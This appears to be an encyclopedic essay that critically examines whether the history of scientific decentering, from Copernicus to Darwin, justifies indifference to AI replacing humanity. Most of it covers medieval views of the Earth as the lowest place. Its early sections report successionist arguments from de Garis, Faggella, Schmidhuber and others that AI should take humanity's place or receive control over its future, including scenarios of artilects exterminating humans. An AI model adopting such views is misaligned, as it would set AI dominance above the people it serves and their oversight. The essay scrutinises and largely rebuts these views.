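# Does the history of scientific decentering support indifference to human replacement?

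## The argument from decentering and who makes it

The decentering argument uses a familiar story about the history of science to question whether it matters that human beings continue to exist. It appears mostly in debates over artificial intelligence (AI). In the story, people thought the Earth was the centre of the universe until Nicolaus Copernicus argued that it moves around the Sun. They thought humans were created separately from animals until Charles Darwin argued that the two share ancestors. Sigmund Freud added psychoanalysis to the series, and Carl Sagan retold the story for a mass audience. Machines now do much of what people once thought only the human mind could do. Some writers conclude that attachment to the human species is one more provincial vanity, and that nobody need mind much if machines take humanity's place.

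Hardly anyone states the whole argument in one place. Assembled from the pieces that people do state, it has five steps:

1. People once believed that humanity held a privileged place.
2. Science refuted this belief, and did so repeatedly.
3. The pattern will continue, and intelligence is the next privilege to go.
4. So humanity has no special worth.
5. So caring about human continuity is parochial, and replacement is no loss.

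Human continuity means that human beings and the ways of life they pass on continue to exist. Replacement means that human beings disappear while artificial or other successors carry on.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the dethronement story, a claim about what people used to believe and what scientists then found. Step 3 projects that story forward. None of these steps concerns value, so all three could be true even if human survival mattered enormously. Value first appears in step 4, introduced only by the word "so". Step 5 also combines two claims. A mother who cares more for her own child than for a stranger's may be parochial in some sense, but her child's death is still a loss.

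### Centrality of place and centrality of purpose

Geocentrism is the view that the Earth rests at the centre of the universe. In the version that Claudius Ptolemy worked out in Alexandria in the second century, the Moon, the Sun, the planets and the stars all travel around the Earth. Each planet also moves on a smaller circle, an epicycle, which accounts for its occasional backward drift across the sky. Heliocentrism is the view that the Earth is a planet that moves around the Sun. In *De revolutionibus* (1543), Copernicus proposed that the Earth spins once a day and circles the Sun once a year. In Copernicus's system, much of the backward drift is an effect of perspective. When the Earth overtakes Mars, Mars appears to move backward, as a slower car does when you pass it.

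Both systems are theories of where things are and how they move, and neither includes a claim about what the universe is for. Two terms are therefore needed. Centrality of place means being at the spatial centre of the universe, while centrality of purpose means being what the universe exists for, regardless of location. For example, a hospital exists for its patients, not its boiler, even if the boiler is in the middle of the building and the wards are all at one end.

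The dethronement story tends to merge two claims, that humans are at the centre of the cosmos and that the cosmos exists for them. In *A Persistent Myth*, Stoffel (2022) describes what he calls the Copernican myth, according to which geocentrism presented humankind as "both the centre and the purpose" of the cosmos, so that moving the Earth undermined both. Whether people before Copernicus read their cosmology this way is a question for historians, but the two claims are logically separate whatever the answer. Somebody who believed in 1542 that God made the stars for human benefit could still believe it in 1544 with the Sun in the middle, because astronomers can find out where the Earth is but cannot use a telescope to find out why the stars were made.

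Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, move from the Earth's position to human privilege in two sentences, with very little to connect them. They write that Ptolemy's model put the Earth, "and by extension, humanity", at the centre of the universe, and add that the model's ties to theology reinforced ideas of human exceptionalism and divine favour.

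### What people mean by replacement

People who disagree about replacement often have different events in mind. The most frightening is violent extinction. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, Hugo de Garis (2001) described a lurid version of it. He was then leading a project to build an artificial brain, and he expected such work to produce "artilects" (artificial intellects) of godlike intelligence, which might come to regard humans as pests and exterminate them.

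Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm and hosts a podcast on life after humanity, expects a gentler ending in which humans "fade out" some time after artificial general intelligence arrives. He doubts that people will have much control over this but hopes for "a nice way of bowing out", as he put it in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. In this scenario, the human population could dwindle to zero without anyone dying violently.

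Voluntary handover is different again, because people survive it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had just rejected the suggestion that he or his company supports this. People can also accept a handover without wanting it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who said that permanent disempowerment under a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option and it was better than everybody dying. He thinks humanity is about to lose something, so his resignation has nothing to do with the decentering argument.

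A handover might still lead to replacement. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), a hostile critic of these movements, distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which humans live on beside their superiors, from a "replacement view", on which they do not. Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible because the superior beings would have no reason to keep a useless species that consumes resources. Torres also distinguishes people who want newly built machines to take over from people who want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. This second distinction matters for the decentering argument because people who plan to be uploaded care a good deal about continuity, or at least their own.

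Indifference to replacement is the view that replacement is no loss in itself, which is weaker than the view that replacement would be good. Successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, covers both attitudes, but its best-known supporters are seldom merely indifferent. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber is a clear example. In a 2012 talk quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, he advised his listeners to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone" towards greater complexity and to be content with that. Five years later, he went further in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, saying that humans will "no longer occupy the summit of creation" and should be "delighted" to take part in the process.

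Elon Musk's remarks have moved in a similar direction, though his current position is harder to determine. In 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for a machine intelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system.) In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacement. They may be right, but Musk called the launch of the successor a success without saying what happens to the people who launched it.

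### The argument in use

De Garis makes the purest appeal to cosmic scale, which he calls the "big picture". In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, he compares "a puny 80 years" of human life with a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. Human preoccupations, he writes, "seem pathetic in comparison". He had already concluded in the earlier essay that "the tragedy of seeing the human species wiped out is less significant" than the tragedy of never seeing the artilects born. He concedes that this sounds monstrous and that in human terms it is.

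De Garis argues directly from size to worth here, without appealing to Copernicus, Darwin or the history of decentering. His argument mostly depends on a second claim, that a single artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He gives no argument for this ratio. But his 2008 paper puts the human brain at about 10¹⁶ bit flips per second (a bit flip is one change from 0 to 1 or back) and an artilect the size of an asteroid at 10⁵², which is a trillion trillion trillion times as many. If that is where the figure comes from, he is measuring worth by processing speed. This is a strange measure, and his own paper contains a counterexample. He remarks that the best supercomputers of the day had nearly reached the brain's rate and were still "far from being intelligent by human standards", and nobody thought that switching one off was nearly as bad as killing a person.

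The big picture makes artilects look insignificant too, since a machine the size of an asteroid is invisible among a trillion trillion stars. De Garis can reply that artilects would travel through the cosmos and reshape it, which humans cannot do. But that reply relies on the artilects' powers, and no longer on the smallness of human beings.

De Garis is not indifferent to human replacement. He considers himself both a "Cosmist", who wants to build artilects, and a "Terran", who opposes building them for fear of extermination, and he says he published to give humanity the chance to stop. When he asks audiences at his talks whether to build artilects despite the risk, they split roughly evenly, between 60/40 and 40/60. These people chose to hear about artilects, so their answers are weak evidence of what others think.

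Faggella drew the same contrast of scales in a more polished form at an invitation-only symposium he organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The guests included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them they could either tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or "ask the cosmic questions". The journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

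This is effective rhetoric, and the room applauded loudly, but the argument depends on its labels. Being cosmic does not make a question better. People who care whether humanity continues mostly care about their children, their languages, their cities and the other things that human beings do and hand on, and few of them have strong feelings about chromosomes.

Faggella then offered a reason. He suggested that consciousness may be a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value beyond human imagining, he asked why we shouldn't let it. This is not a decentering argument, because it assumes that something humans have is of the highest cosmic importance and depends on who would carry it best.

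Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because the AIs had been trained on human text, and said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with it". He took comfort in the idea that something human would continue, which suggests that human continuity mattered to him even though he sounded indifferent.

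The symposium offered plenty of cosmic perspective but little history. Cambria and colleagues give the full history, calling AI a fourth decentering revolution after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. They use "cognitive decentering" to mean the displacement of humans from the perceived apex of intelligence. Their evidence includes AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaGo, which beat professional players at the board game Go. They hold that the displacement occurs whether or not AI is conscious, since it concerns what machines can do. They therefore endorse steps 1 to 3 of the argument.

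They do not go on to step 4. They write that dignity "need not be grounded in cognitive supremacy". They imagine AI systems that outdo people at everything, including ethical deliberation, and ask where people would then find identity and purpose, but not whether there should still be people. They recommend policies that preserve human dignity, and they want AI to be "a partner in human flourishing", although they admit that nobody knows how, or whether, the partnership will work in the much longer term. They come closest to a charge of parochialism when they offer a Freudian diagnosis, that those who dismiss AI as a mere tool and those who dread it as a rival are both protecting a flattering self-image. But that diagnosis is only about how people react to AI. Anyone who cites the paper, with Hinton's name on it, as support for replacement has misread it.

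Other authors draw different conclusions from the same history. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh also begins with Copernicus and expects AI to teach people that human intelligence is "nothing special". He infers that the moment when machines pass it isn't special either, so there is no reason to expect runaway growth in machine intelligence from then on. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson comes closer to indifference in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014). He thinks that the next evolutionary leap beyond humans will probably be no more "troubling" than earlier ones, and that the topic upsets people because it threatens their "perceived cosmic primacy". But he also allows for a symbiosis that benefits both humans and machines.

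In BBVA OpenMind's *interstellar travel and post humans*, the astronomer Martin Rees denies that humans are the last branch of the evolutionary tree, since the future is so much longer than the past. In the same sentence he suggests that they may be "of cosmic significance" for starting the transition to silicon-based life. So the long view that is supposed to make humans negligible can also make them pivotal, depending on what one looks for.

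### Decentering and the value of AI minds

Successionists rely on decentering less than their language suggests. In Vox, Samuel defines them as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and who object to holding AIs down because AIs could become humanity's moral superiors. That objection is based on the heir's worth. Faggella's definition of a worthy successor, which Sutner quotes, is also based on worth. It describes an entity with more capability, more intelligence, a greater ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". The word "subsequently" appears to make moral value follow from capability. The philosopher Derek Shiller has likewise defended replacement by appealing to the better lives that artificial successors might lead.

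Other supporters rely on survival or inevitability. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of argument, includes a group of chains on AI as humanity's protector or successor. In that group, four speakers argue that biological humans are too fragile for interstellar travel and that machines could carry Earth's life and legacy onward. Their case for succession rests on the wish that something of humanity should last, though four speakers are too few to show how common this view is. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), says in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* that succession is "inevitable" and that people should not resist it. De Garis lists six arguments for the Cosmists. One is the big picture, two treat the building of artilects as a kind of religion, and three concern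 forces, such as military rivalry, that he expects to drive the work forward whatever anybody wants.

Still, decentering gives successionists an answer to a common objection. Most people, when they hear that a machine could do everything better, feel that human beings matter anyway. A successionist can reply that they are repeating the old mistake of putting humans at the center. The notes to an episode of Faggella's podcast credit a guest, the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, with the claim that humanity is "not the center of value", which is step 4 in astronomical terms. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, gives the popular version. Unless people have souls, he writes, "there's nothing physically special about us". Shapiro used to believe in replacement and now rejects it, but he still finds the case compelling. Larry Page's complaint that Musk was being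 "speciesist" about digital minds is a similar reply that doesn't appeal to astronomy.

Decentering alone, however, cannot justify Schmidhuber's delight. If step 4 is right and humanity has no special worth, nothing follows about the worth of machines, which are no more at the centre of the universe than people are. The five steps could support indifference at most. To welcome replacement, a successionist has to add that machines would be worth more than humans, and would have to show that the successors have experiences and that those experiences are better or more valuable than human ones. If that could be shown, it would be an argument for replacement even if the Earth were at the centre of the universe.

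## The Earth as the lowest place in medieval cosmology

The dethronement story begins with Copernicus, who supposedly humbled people by moving the Earth out of the centre of the universe. This would have been humbling only if the centre was a good place to be. Since the 1930s, a number of historians have argued that educated people in the Middle Ages thought it was the worst place in the universe, the bottom, where heavy and dirty matter collected. If so, Copernicus moved humanity up. The historians' argument rests partly on ancient physics and partly on what people wrote about the Earth, and most of those writers took the physics for granted.

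### How the centre came to be the bottom

Medieval cosmology took its physics from Aristotle, who wrote in the fourth century BC and held that everything below the Moon consists of four elements. In *The Discarded Image*, a guide to the medieval view of the universe, C. S. Lewis (1964) explains that each element combines two qualities: earth is cold and dry, water cold and moist, air hot and moist, and fire hot and dry. Each element also has a natural place and moves there in a straight line unless something stops it. Earth goes to the centre, water settles on top of it, air lies above the water, and fire rises to a shell just under the Moon. Dennis Danielson, in *Paradise Lost and the Cosmological Revolution*, shows how well this fits everyday experience. A stone falls through air and water until it hits something solid, while a bubble released at the bottom of a lake rises to the surface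 and joins the air.

Medieval writers said that a stone had a "kindly enclyning", a natural inclination, towards its proper place. According to Lewis, they held that stones merely exist and do not feel, so they did not think stones had wishes. The phrase was a figure of speech, as is the modern statement that stones obey the law of gravitation.

In Aristotle's theory, a stone falls toward the centre of the universe, not toward the Earth itself, whereas for Newton it falls because the Earth is a huge mass. If the Earth were moved to where the Moon is, Aristotle's theory implies that a stone dropped from its surface would fall back to the old centre. The Earth is in the middle only because heavy matter collected there. *The Copernican myths* (Singham, 2007) distinguishes being the centre from being *at* the centre, and adds that Aristotle's reasons for placing the Earth at the centre had to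 do with physics and not with human self-importance. Aristotle used the same reasoning in *On the Heavens* to explain why the Earth stays still, since no part of it could leave the centre unless something forced it to.

Aristotle's account of the heavens introduced the idea that the centre is a bad place. Nobody whose records he knew had seen a new star appear or an old one decay, and the movements of the sky looked perfectly regular. He concluded that everything from the Moon upward consists of a fifth substance, aether, which never changes and moves only in circles, while everything that is born, rots or dies belongs below the Moon. Because comets come and go, astronomers put them below the Moon too, for nearly two thousand years. Aristotle also held that aether is nobler the farther it is from us, which made distance from the Earth a measure of worth.

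People thought of the sky as above and the ground as below long before anyone knew that the Earth was round, and Stoffel argues that this discovery strengthened the contrast. If the world is flat, it is hard to say what lies beneath the ground. If it is spherical, height is distance from the centre, so the centre is the only point with nothing beneath it. Someone who dug past the centre would be climbing. The centre is also as far as anything can be from every part of the sky at once.

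Ancient writers drew this conclusion themselves. *Pre-Copernican geocentrism was anything but geoelevantic (in the sense of anthropocentric)* (2009) quotes two of them. Macrobius, a Roman whose commentary on Cicero was a standard book in the Middle Ages, wrote around 400 that only the middle of a sphere can count as its bottom. Simplicius, who commented on Aristotle in the sixth century, warned readers not to confuse the middle point of the universe with its most honourable part, which corresponds to the heart in an animal. He thought this part was the sphere of the fixed stars, because that sphere contains all the rest and carries it round.

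### Vertical and spherical pictures

Modern readers find it hard to keep in mind that the centre was the lowest place, because in ordinary life the centre is usually the best place to be. The student in Stoffel's dialogue objects that the person in the middle of a lecture theatre is a professor, not some halfwit. Stoffel answers that a diagram of the planets does not settle which positions are good. People judge the positions by a separate scheme, which he calls a topography, and two topographies were in use.

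In the vertical picture, people ignore the southern half of the universe and imagine the planets stacked above their heads. The stars are at the top, the Sun is halfway up and the Earth is at the bottom. Power and movement come down from above. God can be placed above the stars and Satan under the ground. In the spherical picture, the source of power is in the middle, and its effects spread outward and weaken with distance. Stoffel connects the vertical picture with geocentrism and the spherical one with heliocentrism, especially Kepler's. He presents the distinction as his own model, to be judged by how well it fits the texts.

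In 1536 Nicholas Schönberg, a cardinal, wrote to Copernicus urging him to share his work, and summed up the new system by saying that the Sun has the lowest, and thus the central, place in the universe. In *The great Copernican cliché*, Danielson (2001) draws attention to the order of the words. Schönberg treats "lowest" as the basic description and infers "central" from it. A reader who thought this way would see the new system as raising the Earth and demoting the Sun, while one who had absorbed the spherical picture would see the Earth losing the best place.

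The Earth's bad reputation was more than a play on the word "low", because medieval writers sometimes put God in the middle of the universe and still gave the Earth the worst place, at the edge. Lewis gives two examples. In the *Paradiso*, Dante sees God as a point of light with rings of angels turning round it, the smallest and nearest ring moving fastest. Alanus ab Insulis, a twelfth-century poet, compares the universe to a city. The Emperor sits in the central castle, the angelic knights live in the lower heavens, and human beings are outside the city wall. Lewis coined the word "anthropoperipheral" for a universe with humanity at its edge.

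### What people wrote about the Earth

Macrobius also described how the world took shape. The purest matter rose and became aether, slightly heavier matter became air, and matter dense enough to touch became water. Whatever was beyond saving sank to the lowest point, into unending cold, and became the Earth. Lewis calls it "the cosmic dust-bin". Chalcidius, who translated Plato's *Timaeus* into Latin and wrote a commentary on it, explained the Earth's position in a more cheerful but hardly more flattering way. He said the Earth is at the centre for the convenience of the heavenly bodies, which dance in circles and need something to dance around.

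Jewish, Muslim and Christian authors all held some version of this view. Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, argued for it most carefully, in a chapter of his *Guide for the Perplexed* called *A Parallel between the Universe and Man*. He compares the universe to a single living being. The outermost sphere is its ruling part, as the heart is an animal's. The sphere is always moving and moves everything else, and if it stopped, everything would perish. One difference he lists is location. An animal's heart is in the middle, where the other organs shield it from injury, while the outermost sphere needs no shield because nothing outside it could hurt it. In both cases, he says, a part matters less the farther it is from the ruling part. So matter in the universe becomes cloudier, more solid, more sluggish and darker towards the centre, which is farthest from the source of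 light and motion.

Danielson collects many more passages. Al-Biruni (d. 1048) wrote in a handbook of astrology that the Earth is at the centre, which "is in reality the lowest part". Thomas Aquinas, in his commentary on Aristotle's *On the Heavens* (about 1272), wrote that all the spheres encircle the Earth and called the Earth *ignobilissima*, the most ignoble of bodies.

The most famous setting of this idea is Dante's *Inferno*, where hell is inside the Earth and Satan is fixed at its exact midpoint, which is also the centre of the universe. He is frozen in ice rather than surrounded by flames. Danielson explains that this was good physics as well as poetic justice, because fire belongs up under the Moon, whereas Aristotle's followers classed ice as earth because it is solid.

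Renaissance writers still used this language. In a 1486 speech later titled *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, Giovanni Pico della Mirandola placed us among "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world". Michel de Montaigne wrote in 1568, twenty-five years after Copernicus's book was published, that we are lodged in "the worst and deadest part of the universe", on the lowest floor of the house.

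Some of these passages are better evidence than others. Montaigne was attacking human presumption, so he had good reason to choose the bleakest picture available, and Dante needed a location for Satan. Al-Biruni and Aquinas are more convincing because they had less reason to emphasize the Earth's lowness. Al-Biruni was writing for students of astrology and Aquinas was explaining a work of physics, and both mention it in passing, as something their readers would already know. Everyone in the collection was highly educated, so we can't tell from these passages how far down the social scale the idea went.

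### The Copernicans on the Earth's promotion

An argument against heliocentrism provides even better evidence. In 1640 John Wilkins, an English clergyman who argued that the Earth moves, listed three objections that his opponents drew from natural philosophy. The first, as Danielson quotes it, began from "the vileness of our earth". His opponents reasoned that the Earth consists of baser matter than anything else in the universe, so it must be at the centre, the worst place and the farthest from the pure and incorruptible heavens.

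Wilkins replied that the objection assumes that bodies are as far apart in space as they are in nobility, that the Earth is made of worse stuff than the other planets, and that the centre is the worst place. He thought all three assumptions were very uncertain, if not plainly false. Almost a century after *De revolutionibus*, these critics thought Wilkins was giving the Earth more honour than it deserved. If they had considered the centre a place of honour, they would have accused him of demoting the Earth.

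Thirty years earlier, Galileo Galilei had argued against the same prejudice in the *Sidereus Nuncius* (1610), the short book that announced his discoveries with the telescope. He explained that the faint glow on the dark part of a crescent Moon is sunlight reflected by the Earth. The Earth therefore lights up the Moon just as the Moon lights up the Earth, which Galileo described as a fair exchange. Some people, he wrote, shut the Earth out of the dance of the stars because they think it has neither motion nor light. He answered that it moves, outshines the Moon, and "is not the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect".

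Both sides of the dispute over Copernicus described the Earth's traditional place as far from heaven. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, defending the traditional reading of the Bible in 1615, wrote that the Earth is "very far from heaven" and sits motionless at the centre of the world. In Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632, the character who speaks for Galileo says that Copernicans want to "ennoble" the Earth and put it back in heaven, from which the philosophers had banished it.

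Stoffel says that Galileo thought in terms of the spherical picture himself but knew the vertical one well, and used it to make the old system look bad and the new one look good. Because Galileo was trying to win converts, his remarks are a poor guide to what he privately felt about the Earth. They are still good evidence that his readers had heard the Earth disparaged, since denying the insult would not have persuaded them otherwise.

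Johannes Kepler was even more enthusiastic. Replying to Galileo in 1610, he argued that human beings, who were made for contemplation and have eyes for the purpose, could not stay at rest in the centre and had to travel round the Sun each year, with the Earth as their boat. Moving lets an observer compare views from different positions, as surveyors do. Kepler added that the Earth's orbit is exactly in the middle of the principal globes, with Mars, Jupiter and Saturn outside it and Venus, Mercury and the Sun inside. Stoffel points out that there are three on each side only if the Sun counts as a globe. Kepler even felt sorry for the inhabitants of Jupiter because they had a worse view, and he supposed that God had given them four moons as consolation.

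Kepler evidently wanted human beings to have a privileged place, and he would probably have found them one in any system. The arithmetic shows how easily a determined person can find privilege in a diagram, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the Copernicans' testimony. Their testimony does show how they described the Earth's new position.

In the letter to Pope Paul III that opens *De revolutionibus*, Copernicus says it began to annoy him that philosophers could not agree on a reliable theory of the motions of the universe, which the best and most orderly of craftsmen had framed "for our sake". Some piety was to be expected in a letter to a pope, but this claim about the universe's purpose also supports his complaint. If a good craftsman made the world for us, we ought to be able to understand how it runs, so a muddled astronomy must be the astronomers' fault.

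Maimonides believed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, but in another chapter of the *Guide* he warned his readers not to think that the spheres and the angels exist for our sake. Copernicus took the Earth out of the centre but still thought that the universe existed for our sake. The two beliefs are logically independent, and these cases show that people have held each without the other.

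### The historians' revision from Lovejoy to Danielson

The modern correction of the story usually starts with the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy, though the point was incidental to his argument. In *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy (1936) first showed that the medieval universe was thought to be vast. Ptolemy had called the Earth a dot beside the heavens, and Maimonides calculated that a man walking forty leagues a day would need about 8,700 years to get from the centre of the Earth to the top of Saturn's sphere, a distance Lovejoy converts to 125 million miles. In the passage that later writers quote most often, which *A Humble Abode* (2010) reproduces, Lovejoy wrote that the centre "was not a position of honor" but the bottom of creation. Since hell was at the actual midpoint, he called the medieval world "diabolocentric", or centred on the devil, in the spatial sense.

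Lovejoy's larger claim was that the ideas that most changed people's sense of their place in the universe came from Platonist philosophy, not from Copernicus's hypothesis or the next two centuries of astronomical discoveries. If he was right, step 2 of the decentering argument credits science with a change that came mostly from metaphysics. He offered little proof that medieval cosmology treated the centre as the lowest place. Stoffel remarks that historians of this first period made the point in scattered comments and cited hardly any texts to support it, because it wasn't their subject.

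In 1964, Lewis supplied texts, mostly from late Roman authors and medieval poets, and also tried to find out what ordinary people imagined. According to the *South English Legendary*, a popular collection in verse, a man travelling upward at a little over forty miles a day would not reach the stars in 8,000 years. That makes more than 117 million miles, not far from the figure Lovejoy took from Maimonides, so on this point at least, the scholars' picture of the universe had reached a wider public. But the passage is evidence only of how far away the stars were thought to be, not of how people valued the Earth.

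Lewis also argued that the Earth was small in an absolute sense in the medieval universe, because that universe was finite and its largest object, the outermost sphere, set a fixed standard of size. In an endless universe even galaxies are small, so the Earth's smallness is much less humbling. He recommended that his readers walk outside for half an hour on a starry night and try to see the stars as high up instead of far away.

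In *Geocentrism as a Humiliation for Man*, the French philosopher Rémi Brague (1997) continued the revision that Lovejoy and others had begun. He added passages that he had not seen anyone cite, most of them from texts written in Arabic or Hebrew, which made it much harder to dismiss the low Earth as a peculiarity of Christian preachers. In a later book, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, he also claimed that people found the Copernican hypothesis flattering rather than wounding and that some resisted it for that reason, a description that fits Wilkins's opponents.

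Brague also addresses the counterexamples, but less convincingly. In a passage that *Quote of the Day* (2012) reproduces, he notes that the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, in a long study of the Copernican world, quotes only one classical text that treats the central position as a privilege. In it, Seneca says that Nature set us in the middle of her creation so that we could look all round it. Brague replies that the position hardly works to man's advantage. This overstates a good case, because an all-round view of the universe is an advantage, and Kepler valued it so highly that he made it a reason for leaving the centre. Brague admits one medieval exception, the Jewish theologian Saadia Gaon, but sets him aside as at odds with everyone else.

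In January 2001 Danielson, a professor of English, presented the case to the scientists who kept repeating the story, in a lecture to a joint meeting of American astronomers and physics teachers in San Diego. Lovejoy, Lewis and Brague had written chiefly about people before Copernicus. Danielson added the Copernicans' own words and a distinction between literal and figurative centres. He recalls a Londoner who showed him Piccadilly Circus and announced that it was the centre of the universe. The Londoner was making a claim about the place's importance, which astronomy could not have refuted. Danielson concludes that being at the geometrical centre has no necessary connection with being important, and the views of Maimonides and Copernicus together support this.

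Danielson also makes the stronger claim that the old cosmology pointed to "the sheer grossness of humankind and its abode". The evidence is excellent for the abode but much thinner for humankind, because most of the passages concern matter and location, and few describe the people who live there. Danielson tells of an acquaintance who wept on leaving a humble basement flat because his family had been so happy in it. He uses the story to show that a universe can feel cosy without anybody in it being vain, but it also shows that a poor dwelling need not reflect badly on its tenants. The Earth's low position doesn't make people unimportant if its central position doesn't make them important.

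### What is left of step 1

The first step of the decentering argument says that people once believed humanity held a privileged place. If "place" means physical location, almost none of the ancient and medieval authors whom these historians quote believed this. Cambria and colleagues are right that humanity was at the centre of Ptolemy's universe. Aquinas would have agreed, but he would not have considered that position an honour.

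A defender of the argument can reply that "place" was always a metaphor, and that the real belief was that the universe exists for human beings. Some people certainly believed that. But this change to step 1 creates a problem for step 2, which says that science repeatedly refuted the belief. Copernicus could not have refuted it by arguing that the Earth moves, and he affirmed it in the letter at the front of his book. So the defender has to show that some later discovery refuted it, or start the series with Darwin. Either way, the series loses Copernicus, its oldest and best-known member.

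The Earth's low position does not completely refute step 1, though. People who thought they lived in the dustbin of the universe could still have thought they were its most important creatures.

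## Why a lowly place did not mean a lowly status

Pico della Mirandola's *Oration* places humans in a lower world with filthy parts and still gives them a high status. Danielson quotes the remark about filth, but the speech is about why man is the most fortunate of creatures, why nothing is more wonderful and why even the stars should envy his condition. In Pico's account of creation, God put intelligences above the heavens, gave souls to the heavenly globes and filled the filthy regions with animals. He then wanted someone to ponder the work, love its beauty and marvel at its size. So he made man last and told him, "We have set you at the centre of the world", because from there he could more easily look at everything in it.

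Çimen (2023), in *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism before the Copernican Revolution?*, reread three of the writers Danielson had cited, Pico, Aquinas and Montaigne, and looked beyond the passages Danielson had used. Çimen started from the fact that seventeenth-century writers such as Bernard de Fontenelle praised Copernicus for humbling human vanity, which would be odd if nobody had ever been vain about living at the centre. Brague and Danielson knew of only one medieval author who had been, but Çimen thinks there were more.

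After complaining about humanity's low place in the universe, Montaigne mocks human presumption. In imagination, he writes, man climbs above the circle of the Moon, brings the sky under his feet and makes himself equal to God. Stoffel (2001), in *Géocentrisme, héliocentrisme, anthropocentrisme*, quotes another passage in which Montaigne asks who persuaded man that the sky has kept moving for so many centuries for his convenience, and asks to see the document that granted him this privilege. The mockery would have been pointless unless some of his readers believed both that they lived at the bottom of the universe and that the rest of it served them.

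Çimen calls this an association between geocentrism and anthropocentrism. But "association" can mean that people held both beliefs, or that they held one because of the other. Montaigne is evidence only that people held both. Pico offers a little evidence of a connection, since his God places man at the centre for the sake of the view. But Pico's man has his purpose before God places him there, and the central position is more a convenience to him than an honour.

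### Maimonides and Aquinas on whether the heavens serve us

People who agreed that the Earth was in the middle still argued about whether the universe existed for human beings. Maimonides took both sides at different times. In his twenties, he wrote in his commentary on the Mishnah, the early collection of Jewish law, that the purpose of the world and everything in it was "a wise and good individual man". In the later *Guide*, he warned against this belief and, as Çimen points out, blamed it for most of the confusion about why things exist. The Earth was at the centre of the universe in both books, so its position cannot have changed his mind.

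One argument against human importance concerned size. Aquinas had to answer the objection that a wise craftsman would not make very large instruments to produce a small work, so the enormous heavens can hardly be tools for the benefit of tiny human beings. De Garis's "big picture" relies on much the same contrast, which Maimonides had already drawn in the twelfth century, before the telescope was invented.

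Aquinas answered that the heavenly bodies far surpass the human body, but that the rational soul surpasses them by much more. The heavens are therefore a large instrument serving something greater than themselves, and he thought it "not unreasonable" to say that God made them for man's sake. Aquinas also had a scriptural motive. Maimonides had read Isaiah's promise of a brighter Sun as a metaphor, because the Sun seems dark to people in grief and bright to people in great joy. Aquinas objected that this reading went against the authority of holy men.

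Çimen infers that Aquinas linked the Earth's central position with human importance, because in his physics the heavens that serve us also turn around us. This reads too much into Aquinas's reply, which he bases on the soul and scripture. He could have kept his comparison between souls and stars unchanged even if he had learned that the Earth was the third planet from the Sun. Aquinas does show that the same person could call the Earth the most ignoble of bodies and still believe that the noblest bodies existed for the people living on it.

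Other grounds for human dignity did not depend on location either. In the medieval ranking of creatures, Stoffel notes, humans stood above the stars and only a little below the angels. Some historians explain this by the Christian doctrine that God had made humans in his image and had become one of them. For a pagan version of the idea, Stoffel's *La révolution copernicienne et la place de l'Homme dans l'Univers* (1998) quotes Cicero's opinion that nature made human beings upright so that they could look at the sky and learn about the gods. On this view, people live on the Earth mainly to contemplate what is above it, and they could be proud of that role despite their low place.

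### Saadia, Seneca and the value of the middle

Brague and Danielson allow one medieval author as an exception, Saadia Gaon, who wrote in Baghdad in the early tenth century. To find out which creature was the goal of creation, he started from the rule that the most precious things in nature are in the middle of less precious ones. His examples were the stone in the date, which the next tree grows from, the yolk in the egg, which he thought the chick grew from, and the heart in the chest. He reasoned that since the Earth is in the middle of the heavens, the goal of creation must be on the Earth. Earth and water are lifeless and animals lack reason, so the goal must be man.

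Saadia does argue from place to worth, but Brague, in an extract reproduced in *Quote of the Day*, finds that the argument needs more than place. If being in the middle were enough, Saadia would have proved that the Earth itself was the most precious thing in the universe. To get from the planet to its inhabitants, he adds life and then reason as tests of worth, without acknowledging the change. Brague also defends him against a charge of crude self-interest. If Saadia had judged the parts of a date by their usefulness to people, he would have prized the flesh, but he treats it as a protective covering for the stone.

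Brague treats Saadia as an exception partly because later Jewish thinkers attacked Saadia for rating man too highly. Abraham ibn Ezra, a twelfth-century biblical scholar, was the harshest. He replied that the Earth is hardly more than a point beside the heavens, that an actual apple is worth more than the pip that might become one, and that the yolk is the chick's food, not its seed. He added that fruit is a compound of different parts and the heavens are not, so a rule about fruit need not apply to them.

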